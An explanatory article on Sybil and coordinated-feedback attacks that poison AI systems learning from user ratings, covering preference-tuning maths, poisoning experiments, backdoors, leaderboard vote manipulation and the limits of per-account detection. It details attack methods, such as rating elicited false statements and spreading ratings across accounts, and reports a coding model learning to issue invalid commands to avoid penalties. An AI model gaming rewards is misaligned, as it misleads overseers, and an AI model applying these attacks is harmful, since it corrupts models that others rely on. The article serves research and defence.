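# Sybil and coordinated-feedback attacks on AI systems that learn from their users

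## How AI systems learn from users, and what a Sybil attack is

Many AI systems are feedback-driven, meaning that their users' ratings, votes, choices or reactions update their behaviour. For example, a chatbot's operator trains the next version on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a coding assistant's operator records which suggestions programmers keep. Usually all users share a single model, so what it learns from some of them affects its behaviour for everyone.

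In a Sybil attack on a system that learns from user feedback, one party secretly controls many accounts that appear to belong to separate people and tries to use them to steer the shared model. The attacker does not need to break into the operator's computers. Each account asks questions and leaves ratings as any customer might, and the effect comes from their combined activity. This is a form of poisoning, which means supplying training data or feedback chosen to make the trained system behave as the attacker wants.

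### From a click to a changed model

Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, has published an unusually full account of how it trains a model on users' reactions. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026, *Cursor is now a part of SpaceX*), and in November Bonifacic reported that the editor is now called Grok Build (2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Cursor's engineers wrote their accounts before both changes.

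Cursor's Tab model predicts the next edit a programmer will make and, when confident enough, displays it as a suggestion. Pressing the Tab key accepts it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how each acceptance or refusal becomes a number. In their simplified version an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which comes to p − 0.25. So a suggestion is worth showing only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. (The reward in production also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other places in the code.)

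Training then makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. This method, called policy gradient, needs data from the version being trained, so Cursor releases an updated model, watches what users do with it, and updates it again. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours when the three engineers described the process. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

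Composer takes on larger jobs, reading files, running commands and editing code at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that in March 2026 could produce a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, as often as every five hours. Suppose a programmer asks for a bug fix, dislikes the result and types an irritated reply. The editor records the exchange. Cursor's servers convert it into a negative reward signal and pool it with signals from other users' sessions, which together run to billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The training code uses the whole pool to calculate how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses. The new checkpoint then goes through automatic tests, and if they show no significant regression, Cursor releases it to users,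 some of whom have never given any feedback.

The irritated reply has very little effect on its own. Composer's signal is noisy, and training needs large batches to make visible progress. Pooling thousands of sessions handles ordinary noise well, because quirks such as one user's bad mood or another's habit of accepting everything tend to cancel out. But coordinated reactions all push the training in the same direction, so they don't cancel each other out. A bigger batch only dilutes them among a larger number of honest ones.

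Training also optimizes the recorded reward, even when it differs from what the designers intended. At first Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting those commands as failures, and later had to correct Composer's growing tendency to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with live users than in simulated tests, because people with work to finish notice when it isn't done. They also argue that a model that scores higher on a reward that "truly captures what users want" is by definition a better model. This reasoning assumes that the feedback comes from people with work to finish, but accounts following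 a coordinated plan produce the same kind of record without having any such work.

Interaction data can also be used outside the feedback loop that produced it. Cursor, which built the general model Grok 4.5 (July 2026) with SpaceXAI, says the model's training data included trillions of tokens of real exchanges between developers and coding agents.

### Hearts, votes and complaints

Cursor's models learn largely from what programmers do as they work. Chatbot makers also ask users for their opinions directly, and the clearest published case comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love Reaction", a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The team assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the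 response and a label for heart or no heart. They oversampled the examples with hearts until these made up a tenth of the set. They used this data to train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score responses. They then trained the chatbot using the reward model's scores alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

They compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each. A small weight on the heart score raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% over a version that ignored it, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The larger weight also made the chatbot say goodbye more often. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said it turn after turn. In the training data, messages containing the word had been twice as likely as the average message to earn a heart, because people often leave one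 as they close a conversation. A pattern in the reactions to one message in a thousand had unintentionally changed how the system spoke to everyone in that arm of the test.

Scarce ratings also make an attack easier. At 0.1%, a million ordinary messages yield about a thousand hearts, and a group that put a heart on every answer could supply as many with a thousand messages. Han and colleagues acknowledge that user feedback is sometimes adversarial. They tried a light filter against hearts that rewarded unsafe behaviour, saw only marginal gains, kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety score to limit unsafe behaviour. That is a reasonable guard against dangerous answers but a weaker one against plausible falsehoods, which need not look unsafe. The heart model was also poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

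User opinion can also enter when a company decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT updates go through offline tests, expert spot checks, safety evaluations and finally a trial with a small share of users. In the trial, the company looks at thumbs up and down, usage, and pairwise votes, in which a user picks one of two answers shown side by side. The April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users, had also added thumbs data to the training rewards. Coordinated accounts could therefore, in principle, sway both what a model learns and whether it is released, though they could affect the release only if they were in the trial group.

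In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models without ratings, using only the user's next message as feedback. Their method runs the same model a second time with that message added to the prompt as a hint, and compares the probability of each token in the original answer with and without the hint. Tokens that the hint makes less probable count as mistakes, and those it makes more probable count as successes. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO, but the model answers with a whole sentence and the user objects. Training should then remove the extra words. The researchers drew about 50,000 such exchanges from 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on all five benchmark scores they report (from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions, for example), while a smaller model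 lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. They also find that the signal is robust to irrelevant follow-ups, but a planned complaint would be designed to be relevant.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that gets even more training data from a single opinion. It studies assistants that do office and research tasks and get one piece of feedback per task, which in the experiments comes from a simulated user. The system makes extra attempts at the same task in private copies of the workspace, scores those attempts itself using the user's verdict as a reference point, and trains on the scores. One dishonest verdict could therefore distort several training examples. The assistants are small models that users host themselves, so the damage would normally affect only the user who gave the verdict,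 but the same technique in a shared model would spread it to other users.

### The mathematics of preference tuning

Preference tuning is training a model to make approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. For pairwise votes it usually starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns votes into one strength score per option. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

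$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where σ, the logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. If 75 of 100 voters prefer A, the gap that fits best is the logarithm of 75/25, about 1.1. Fifty more votes for B would bring the gap to zero, and the formula has no term for whether fifty people cast them or one.

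A company cannot collect votes on every possible answer, so it trains a reward model to score answers. Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the votes people cast, and the reward model can then score answers that nobody has rated. The language model learns to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. This is how one person's vote on one answer affects other answers that other people receive.

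Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. For any reward, they note, the best trade-off between high scores and little drift has a known form: the starting version's probability for each answer, multiplied by an exponential of the reward and rescaled. Turned round, the formula gives an answer's reward as the logarithm of how much its probability has grown since the start, times a constant β, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a Bradley–Terry comparison of two answers to the same prompt that last term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can:

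$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\bigr)\bigr], \qquad g_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the voter preferred, and y_l is the other answer. The term π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the starting version gave it. The terms g_w and g_l measure how much the probabilities of y_w and y_l have grown since training began, and 𝔼 is an average over all the votes. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, most strongly when the model still ranks the two in the opposite order from the voter.

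A thumbs up on a single answer contains no comparison. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for that case, with a name that honours the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. When approval and disapproval carry equal weight, it reads

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \sigma\!\left(f\,\beta\,\bigl(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0\bigr)\right)\right], \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

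with f equal to +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, and r_θ the same measure of growth as g in the DPO loss. The reference point z_0 measures how far the model has moved from its starting version overall, so an approved answer has to gain probability relative to that general movement. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and in one experiment it still did better after the researchers had thrown away 90% of the approved examples. Thumbs are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons, which makes these results attractive to anyone with a large user base.

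Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that an example loses its influence on KTO training as its reward becomes extreme in either direction. They see this as a possible benefit, because feedback that is very hard to fit is often mislabelled. It is weak protection against an organised group, because the model is identical to its starting version when training begins, so every r_θ is zero and a planned thumbs up gets the same weight as a sincere one. They also show that when users contradict each other about the same two answers, the KTO update favours the majority's choice, while DPO can end up favouring the minority's if the starting model was biased strongly enough towards it. Following the majority is sensible when each rating comes from a different person with an independent opinion, but a handful of accounts can be the majority on a question that few people ask.

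### Sybil accounts and other coordinated feedback

A Sybil account is one of many accounts that a single party secretly controls and presents as separate people. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the name in or before 2002 for a problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers deal with one another directly and one machine can pose as hundreds. John Douceur's 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*, argued that such a network cannot realistically rule the attack out without a central authority to vouch for identities. A system is more exposed if new identities are easy to create, if it accepts input from identities that no trusted party has vouched for, and if it treats all identities alike. A chatbot that offers free registration and gives every user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down equal weight is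 exposed in all three ways.

Coordinated feedback is a wider category than Sybil attacks. It covers ratings or other signals that many accounts give according to a common plan. These accounts can be of four kinds. Invented accounts, the classic case, don't correspond to real people. Hijacked accounts belong to real customers whose logins someone else has taken over. They count as Sybil accounts while the takeover lasts, but they have a genuine history of use, which an attacker has to fake for an invented account. Paid accounts belong to real people, who may have only one account each and who give the ratings they are paid to give. Volunteer accounts belong to people who take part for a cause, a grudge or a joke, perhaps after reading a forum post.

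Paid people and volunteers are not Sybil accounts, so checking that each account belongs to a different person would not stop them. Volunteers pose a further problem, because most people would consider some coordination legitimate, such as customers urging one another to complain about a change they dislike.

The best-known early episode seems to have involved volunteers. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the casual speech of young adults and was meant to learn from the people it talked to. It was soon posting racist and offensive messages. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) quotes the company's explanation: "A coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay." Microsoft suspended the experiment and deleted as many as 96,000 tweets. The record does not show that users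 retrained the model, though people often cite Tay as proof that a crowd can do so. Some of the worst tweets were reportedly text that users had asked Tay to repeat, which requires no learning, and Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw. Tay is an example of strangers acting together against a public AI system, but it provides little evidence about training on feedback.

### What the attacker controls

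*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) represents the operator's feedback data as a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the model's response, and a rating. The attacker has an ordinary user's access, so they choose the prompt and the rating, but the model always writes the response. The attacker also cannot insert a finished example into the training set and has no control over the training code. Earlier studies of poisoned preference data typically assumed an attacker who could dictate both the question and the answer, which is closer to the position of a corrupt employee or data supplier.

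Accounts can reward only what the model produces at least some of the time, so attackers have to find prompts that bring out the answer they want before their ratings can reinforce it. Some other channels loosen this restriction. A programmer using Tab decides whether to accept a suggestion and also writes all the code around it. In the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the user's follow-up is free text, and that text determines which parts of the answer the training will reinforce.

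An outside attacker also does not know which ratings the operator discards, how much weight user feedback carries relative to safety and helpfulness, or when the next training run begins. But anyone with an account can query the finished model, so the attacker can ask each new release the target question and check whether the answer has changed. Where checkpoints come out every five hours, the result of one round of ratings could be visible the same day.

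## How a few hundred coordinated ratings can change a shared model

An attacker can outvote honest users on a single question even if honest ratings far outnumber the attacker's overall. Suppose a chatbot collects a million honest ratings, but only 40 concern the question the attacker cares about, and all 40 favour the correct answer. If the attacker adds 200 votes for a false answer, those votes are only about one in 5,000 of all ratings but five-sixths of the votes on that question. The Bradley–Terry model compares the two answers using only the votes on that question, so it puts the false answer ahead by log(200/40), or about 1.6.

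In a language model, ratings on one subject can also affect answers on another, but coordinated ratings still have more effect than scattered ones. If 200 ratings all reward the same false claim, they push the model's weights in roughly the same direction, and their combined push is about 200 times that of a single rating. When 200 ratings push in unrelated directions, the combined push is typically only about 14 times that of a single rating (the square root of 200). Honest ratings of recipes, tax advice and Python scripts push the weights in many directions, and few of them affect how the model treats the false claim.

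Adding honest data also makes training longer. Operators usually split the data into batches and update the model once per batch, using the average push from the ratings in that batch. Doubling the honest data roughly halves the attacker's share of each batch but also roughly doubles the number of batches, so the attacker's total push over one pass through the data stays about the same. An operator could dilute the attack by using bigger batches and keeping the number of updates fixed, though each honest rating would then count for less too.

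### The *LLM Hypnosis* experiments

Hillel and colleagues, at MIT and IBM Research, tested such an attack on two open 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr-7B-beta and Qwen 2.5-7B. Their main figures are for Zephyr. In the standard experiment, they trained the model on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 represented the attacker and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. They used KTO, the method for single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and then asked the model questions that contained none of the attacker's wording.

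The researchers got the model to produce the false statement with prompts that supply both that statement and a harmless alternative, and leave to chance which one the model repeats. An attacker can therefore come close to writing the model's response. The attacker gives a thumbs up when the false statement appears and a thumbs down when the alternative does. The near-even odds matter because ratings couldn't make the false statement more likely in that setting if the prompt already produced it every time. Qwen produced the false statement 47% of the time, Zephyr 68%, and GPT-5, a much stronger model that the researchers used only to check this step, 43%.

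The attacker's prompt also has to resemble the question that ordinary users will ask later, so that the training carries over to that question. The attack worked better when the researchers added the question to the end of the attacker's prompts.

| What the attacker promoted | Poisoned ratings | All ratings | Test | How often the model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 200 | 2,000 | Choice of two statements | 5% before; 51% after, or 65% with the question added |
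| False financial news | 200 | 2,000 | Choice of two statements | 34% before; 80.7% after |
| False financial news | 100 | 10,100 | Choice of two statements | 34% before; 73% after |
| Insecure code | 200 | 2,000 | Choice of two programs | 53% after |
| Insecure code | 200 | 2,000 | Open request | 60% after |
| Invented animals or false news | 100 to 2,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 | Open question | Back to its original answers |
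| Invented facts, preliminary test | 5,000 | 10,000 | Open question | 16% after |
| An invented animal, with DPO | 200 | 2,000 | Choice, then open question | 11%, then 5% |

The third row is the most direct evidence against dilution. With a hundred honest ratings for every poisoned one, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest the same explanation as above, that poisoned examples push the model in the same direction while honest ones push it in mostly unrelated directions. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed in any of the experiments, so an operator who checked only that kind of test would have seen nothing wrong.

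Before the attack, the model already picked the false headline 34% of the time, because small models often guess on vague financial questions. The researchers argue that this starting rate makes their result conservative. But it may also have made the attack easier, since an unsure model is easier to sway.

The results are much weaker for open questions, which don't give the chatbot two answers to choose from and are the kind most people ask. Even 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000 failed to establish an invented fact. The exception was insecure code, where the attacker rewarded programs that switch off the check that a web connection has reached the genuine server. Zephyr could already write programs with or without this check, so the ratings only had to change which kind it produced. Hillel and colleagues conclude that this is easier than overriding existing knowledge with a new concept.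 The weaker results may also come partly from the training settings. For open questions, the team used a learning rate (the size of each update) one-fifth as large and made three passes through the data, because the model tended to collapse otherwise.

They describe the effects under DPO as comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%, so the attack seems to depend a good deal on the training method. It also faced no real defences, because the researchers assembled the rating records with a script and trained on them directly. A commercial operator might notice 200 almost identical prompts, but would be less likely to if they came from 100 accounts, two from each.

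### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who can see the training data can do more with fewer ratings. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who reverses some of the recorded preferences but can't change the answers. A dishonest paid rater is in this position, as is someone who has taken over raters' accounts. The attacker picks a target answer, finds the comparisons in which the losing answer most resembles it, and reverses those preferences.

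The researchers used 30,000 comparisons about harmful answers to train a reward model built on LLaMA-7B. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, was enough to promote the answer that an honest reward model had scored lowest, with a 100% success rate. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost. They attribute the result to repetition in the dataset, which has a limited range of prompts and many identical answers, so a few flips can cover nearly everything that resembles the target. The attack also affected a language model trained against the poisoned scores. Flipping 1% of the labels raised the rate at which that model picked a randomly chosen target from less than 1% to 93%.

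Other kinds of data were harder to poison. In two of three simulated robot-control tasks, Wu and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and succeeded only slightly more than half the time. On a set of Amazon product ratings, flipping 1% succeeded 60–70% of the time. No single percentage marks the point at which a reward model becomes vulnerable, because that depends heavily on how many honest comparisons resemble the target. The number of people who supplied the comparisons also matters. Seventy annotators produced the safety collection of about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs that the researchers drew on, so four dishonest annotators could have poisoned nearly 6% of it.

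Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out what a single flip does under DPO. They assume a simple kind of model that describes each answer by a fixed list of numerical features and gives each feature an adjustable weight. Let o be the recorded label, +1 if the first answer won and −1 if the second did. Let Δψ be the difference between the two answers' features, and h the difference in how much their log-probabilities have grown since training began. The gradient of the loss, which determines the push on the weights, is

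$$-o\beta\,\sigma(-o\beta h)\,\Delta\psi \;\;\text{before the flip, and}\;\; +o\beta\,\sigma(o\beta h)\,\Delta\psi \;\;\text{after it.}$$

Because σ(t) and σ(−t) add to 1, the difference between the two is oβΔψ, which does not depend on the model's current state, h. Every flip therefore adds a fixed push that an attacker can calculate in advance, and planning the attack means finding a small set of pushes with the right sum.

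Together, the flips have to cancel the pull of the honest data. Let G be the gradient of the honest loss at the model the attacker wants, which measures how strongly honest ratings would pull that model back. Yang and colleagues prove that an exact attack needs at least ‖G‖/(2β) flips, where ‖G‖ is the length of G. The size of the dataset affects this bound only through G, and an honest comparison adds to G only if the attacker's model would evaluate its two answers differently from an honestly trained one. Comparisons about recipes, for example, add nothing if both models evaluate recipes the same way.

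They also give conditions under which no attack of a given size can succeed. If no single push is longer than B, then K flips are certain to fail whenever

$$\|G\|^2 > B^2\bigl(K + \mu K(K-1)\bigr)$$

where μ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the most similar pair of pushes line up. When μ is 0, 400 flips can overcome a pull of at most 20B. When μ is 1, the limit is 400B. This is the advantage of aligned ratings over scattered ones, now in the form of a theorem. The experiments behind it are small, though. In one, the researchers planted an attack of 7 flips among 50 real comparisons, and their methods found all seven. The theory also gives the attacker full knowledge of the dataset, which people who only use a chatbot don't have.

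*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can often revise an existing plan to flip fewer labels with the same effect. The paper's reward model also represents each answer only as a list of features. Different sets of flips that add up to the same total in those features produce the same reward model, so the attacker can search for the set with the fewest flips. The reduction is greatest when there are many comparisons and few features, because a larger dataset offers more alternative sets. The proofs assume that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label by any fraction, which is only approximately possible when each comparison has one or a few votes.

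### Whether more honest data helps

Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about how the size of the dataset affects an attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A hidden behaviour set off by a trigger like this is called a backdoor. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

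The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones they needed. They also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. They suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, which would explain the effect of batching.

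Yang and colleagues, however, cite an earlier proof that an attacker who adds comparisons to a preference dataset needs a number proportional to the dataset's size. The two findings are compatible if the number needed depends on how much of the honest data contradicts the attack. A trigger phrase rarely occurs in ordinary text, so adding clean text does little to counter what the planted documents teach the model about it. An attacker who wants to change how a model ranks answers in general has to outweigh honest comparisons of every kind, so the attacker needs more comparisons as the honest data grows.

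False answers to real questions fall somewhere in between. Few honest users rate answers about an obscure company or a little-used programming library, so a fixed number of ratings may have a large effect there. Popular questions constantly attract new honest ratings. The figure of 250 doesn't transfer directly to either case, because Souly and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents in full, whereas chatbot users write only one side of the conversation.

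### Votes in model rankings

A small share of manipulated votes can change a public chatbot ranking, even when every honest vote counts toward the result. On a site such as LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to fit a Bradley–Terry score to each model. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. Manipulating fewer than 2% of the votes moved many models up two or three places. With about 10%, the largest rise was 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models rose more than ten. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to promote.

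Many of the manipulated votes came from matches that didn't include the promoted model. Suppose model A is just behind model B, and a voter who wants A to win sees B matched against a weak model, C. A vote for C lowers B's score, which can put A ahead. Fleisig and colleagues explain this through the Borda count, an election method in which candidates earn points for every rival that a voter ranks below them. A Bradley–Terry ranking implicitly follows the same rule, ordering models by their average chance of beating the others, so A's position relative to B depends on how B does against every other model.

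Attackers can also raise a model's rank by voting in matches that don't include it, which makes far more votes useful to them. If a site paired 55 models at random, any one of them would appear in fewer than 4% of matches. Some earlier attacks, including one by Huang and colleagues on Chatbot Arena, used only the matches that included the promoted model. Min and colleagues had already extended the method to other matches, but their version recalculates the scores for every vote. Fleisig and colleagues tested a simpler rule that needs no recalculation, in which the attacker votes for the promoted model when it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. This rule raised models by up to 15 places and brought 15 of them into the top five.

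To follow the rule, voters have to work out which models wrote the anonymous answers. For most of the open models tested, the researchers could identify answers with over 80% precision by checking how probable the text was under each candidate model. For closed models, precision was only 40–50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

In another of their strategies, supporters of a model enter prompts of a kind it handles well and then vote honestly. In the simulation, extra votes on Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, and as few as 500 added votes could shift a ranking. Anyone checking these votes one by one would find nothing wrong, because the distortion comes from the choice of prompts.

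The number of votes needed to manipulate a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the ranking's size. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the number of votes in their dataset from a quarter of the original to double, moving a model up the same number of places took roughly the same percentage of votes each time. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. Its rankings for narrower skills such as coding are closer in size to the study's dataset. The researchers did not test this on a live ranking.

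### Poisoning more than one stage

Developers usually train a chatbot in several stages, often first on example answers and then on preferences. The data for these two stages may come from different sources. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor across both stages. A trigger phrase at the end of a prompt was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

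When the researchers poisoned only the first stage, the backdoor initially worked, but DPO training on unpoisoned preference data then cut its success rate to almost zero. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the first stage's data and 1% of the second's raised it to 100%. The researchers describe this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5%, although the percentages refer to different datasets. The first-stage figure is a percentage of the refusal examples only, so 0.5% is about 22 examples.

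The result was more striking when the chatbot was optimised against the scores of a separately trained reward model. Poisoning either dataset alone had little effect, but poisoning both brought the backdoor back in all but the smallest model. Training on honest preferences had evidently suppressed the backdoor without removing it. A developer who tested the effect of each dataset separately could therefore have judged both safe.

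The attack by Sanderson and colleagues used planted training data, so ordinary users could not carry it out just by rating answers. It still matters for systems that learn from feedback, because an operator may use the same users' activity more than once, for instance by taking example answers from their conversations and preferences from their ratings. An operator who checked only the ratings would then miss part of the attack.

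### Repeated updates

Most of these experiments train a model once, but a feedback-driven system keeps learning. If an attack makes a false answer more common, more honest users will see it and rate it, and their ratings may correct the error or reinforce it.

A simplified calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the false one with probability p. Let s be the net approval of the false answer among honest users who rate it, meaning the share of thumbs up minus the share of thumbs down, and let c be the same for the correct answer. If n honest ratings arrive between updates and training simply makes approved answers more likely, their average effect on the log-odds of the false answer is proportional to

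$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,(s-c)$$

The factor p is there because people can rate the false answer only when they see it. The model also has less room to change as one answer becomes dominant, which the factor 1 − p accounts for.

Suppose 1,000 honest ratings arrive per round and net approval is 0.4 lower for the false answer. When the model gives that answer 1% of the time, the correction from honest ratings is about 4 units per round. The correction peaks at 100 units, when the model gives the false answer half the time. Coordinated accounts that supply a steady push of 50 units could therefore raise the false answer to about 15%, where honest ratings would balance them. Honest ratings could not stop a steady push of more than 100. Honest users are a weak defence early on, when few of them have seen the problem, and on questions that few people ask.

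All of this assumes that honest users can tell that the answer is wrong. If they approve of both answers equally, s − c is zero and their ratings leave the attacker's gains unchanged. Insecure code could easily produce this result, because a program that skips a security check still runs, and a programmer in a hurry may be happy with it. If users prefer the false answer, s − c is positive and honest ratings reinforce it, so the attacker only needs to make the answer common enough for people to start seeing it.

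People sometimes prefer answers that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with the chatbot Claude. At least in the short term, users gave favourable ratings to conversations that had the potential to disempower them, roughly by undermining their own judgement. This is only suggestive evidence about s and c, because the ratings applied to whole conversations and the study could not show how the same people would have rated a better response.

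Recommendation systems have a related loop, in which a user's likes determine what they see next. *The Like Trap* (2026) simulated such a system with language models acting as users and planted posts designed to work in five stages. The simulated users liked many posts from the first two stages in the first 100 rounds. Those likes changed what the system showed them later, and posts from the last stage appeared mainly after round 100.

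An attack can also fade once the attacker stops. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 updates. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. If an operator updates its model every few hours, honest feedback has more chances to undo the damage, but an attacker can also see when to send another round of ratings.

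### What is on record

These experiments used models, datasets or simulations that the researchers controlled. Hillel and colleagues told major AI companies about the weakness but did not test it on a commercial service. None of the studies documents a campaign that changed a deployed language model through its feedback training, and Tay, the case people cite most often, does not clearly show one either.

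*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined real chat logs and found that many of the prompts that led to positive feedback were attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Users praised the model to encourage it to continue with harmful tasks. As far as the logs show, these users acted independently, and praise within a conversation changes the shared model only if the operator later trains on it.

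The lack of a documented campaign is only weak evidence that none has taken place. Outsiders can't usually inspect an operator's rating logs, and a false answer to one narrow question looks much like the mistakes language models make anyway.

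## Why checking one account at a time fails

An operator's most natural defence against dishonest feedback is single-user detection, which means checking each account's activity on its own and ignoring the accounts that behave badly. This can work well against people who misbehave repeatedly, but it fails when an attacker spreads the same ratings over so many accounts that none has much of a record.

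### Trolls with a track record

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, Meta AI, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark built to measure what an operator gains by looking at whole user records. The task is to train a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Simulated users each supply about ten labeled messages. In the main test, half the users are honest and half are trolls who reverse 80% of their labels. The training sets contain only 200 messages, from about 20 users, because the task would otherwise be too easy.

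A classifier trained on all the data had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when every user was honest. The researchers then tried several filters, which used models trained on part of the data to predict the labels of the rest and looked for labels that clashed with the predictions. Deleting every message with a clashing label reduced the error to 19%. The best filter first discarded everything from users whose labels clashed too often, then deleted the remaining clashing messages. This reduced the error to 12%, close to the 8% that perfect knowledge of the trolls would have given.

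Only 54% of the messages the filter removed were troll messages, so it also threw away a good deal of honest data. This did little harm here, since filtering raised the error only from 4% to 5% when there were no trolls.

Ju and colleagues attribute the improvement to trolls' tendency to be "repeat offenders". They found the same advantage in 527 messages from members of the public to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, where scores that included a user's other messages identified bad messages more accurately than scores based on each message alone.

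The filter failed against trolls who sent only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognise, and labelled them all safe. Ordinary training gave an error of 21%, and the filter that had worked best elsewhere raised it to 28%. Ju and colleagues suspect this happened partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind. The models that checked the labels had learned from the same data, so they had no correct examples to compare with the false ones. A similar shortage would arise if an attacker promoted a false claim on a subject that few honest users rate.

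The filter also needs several labels from each user. One version scores a message by combining its own trustworthiness with the average trustworthiness of the user's other messages, but a user who has sent only one message has no others to average. The best filter has the same limitation, because a user with a single label clashes with the predictions either 0% or 100% of the time. Discarding that user is the same as deleting the message. This leaves only the message-by-message filter, which left an error of 19% in the main test.

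### The same ratings from more accounts

A short calculation shows why this problem is general. Suppose honest users approve of an answer with probability p, and an attacker's account approves of it with probability p + d. Over k ratings, the attacker's account adds on average kd more approvals than an honest one would. To measure the evidence against the account, take the probability of its record if it belongs to the attacker, divide by the probability if it belongs to an honest user, and take the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds that the account is dishonest by about 2.7. For modest values of d, the average evidence is

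$$E \approx \frac{k\,d^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

while M such accounts together raise the number of approvals by

$$S = M\,k\,d.$$

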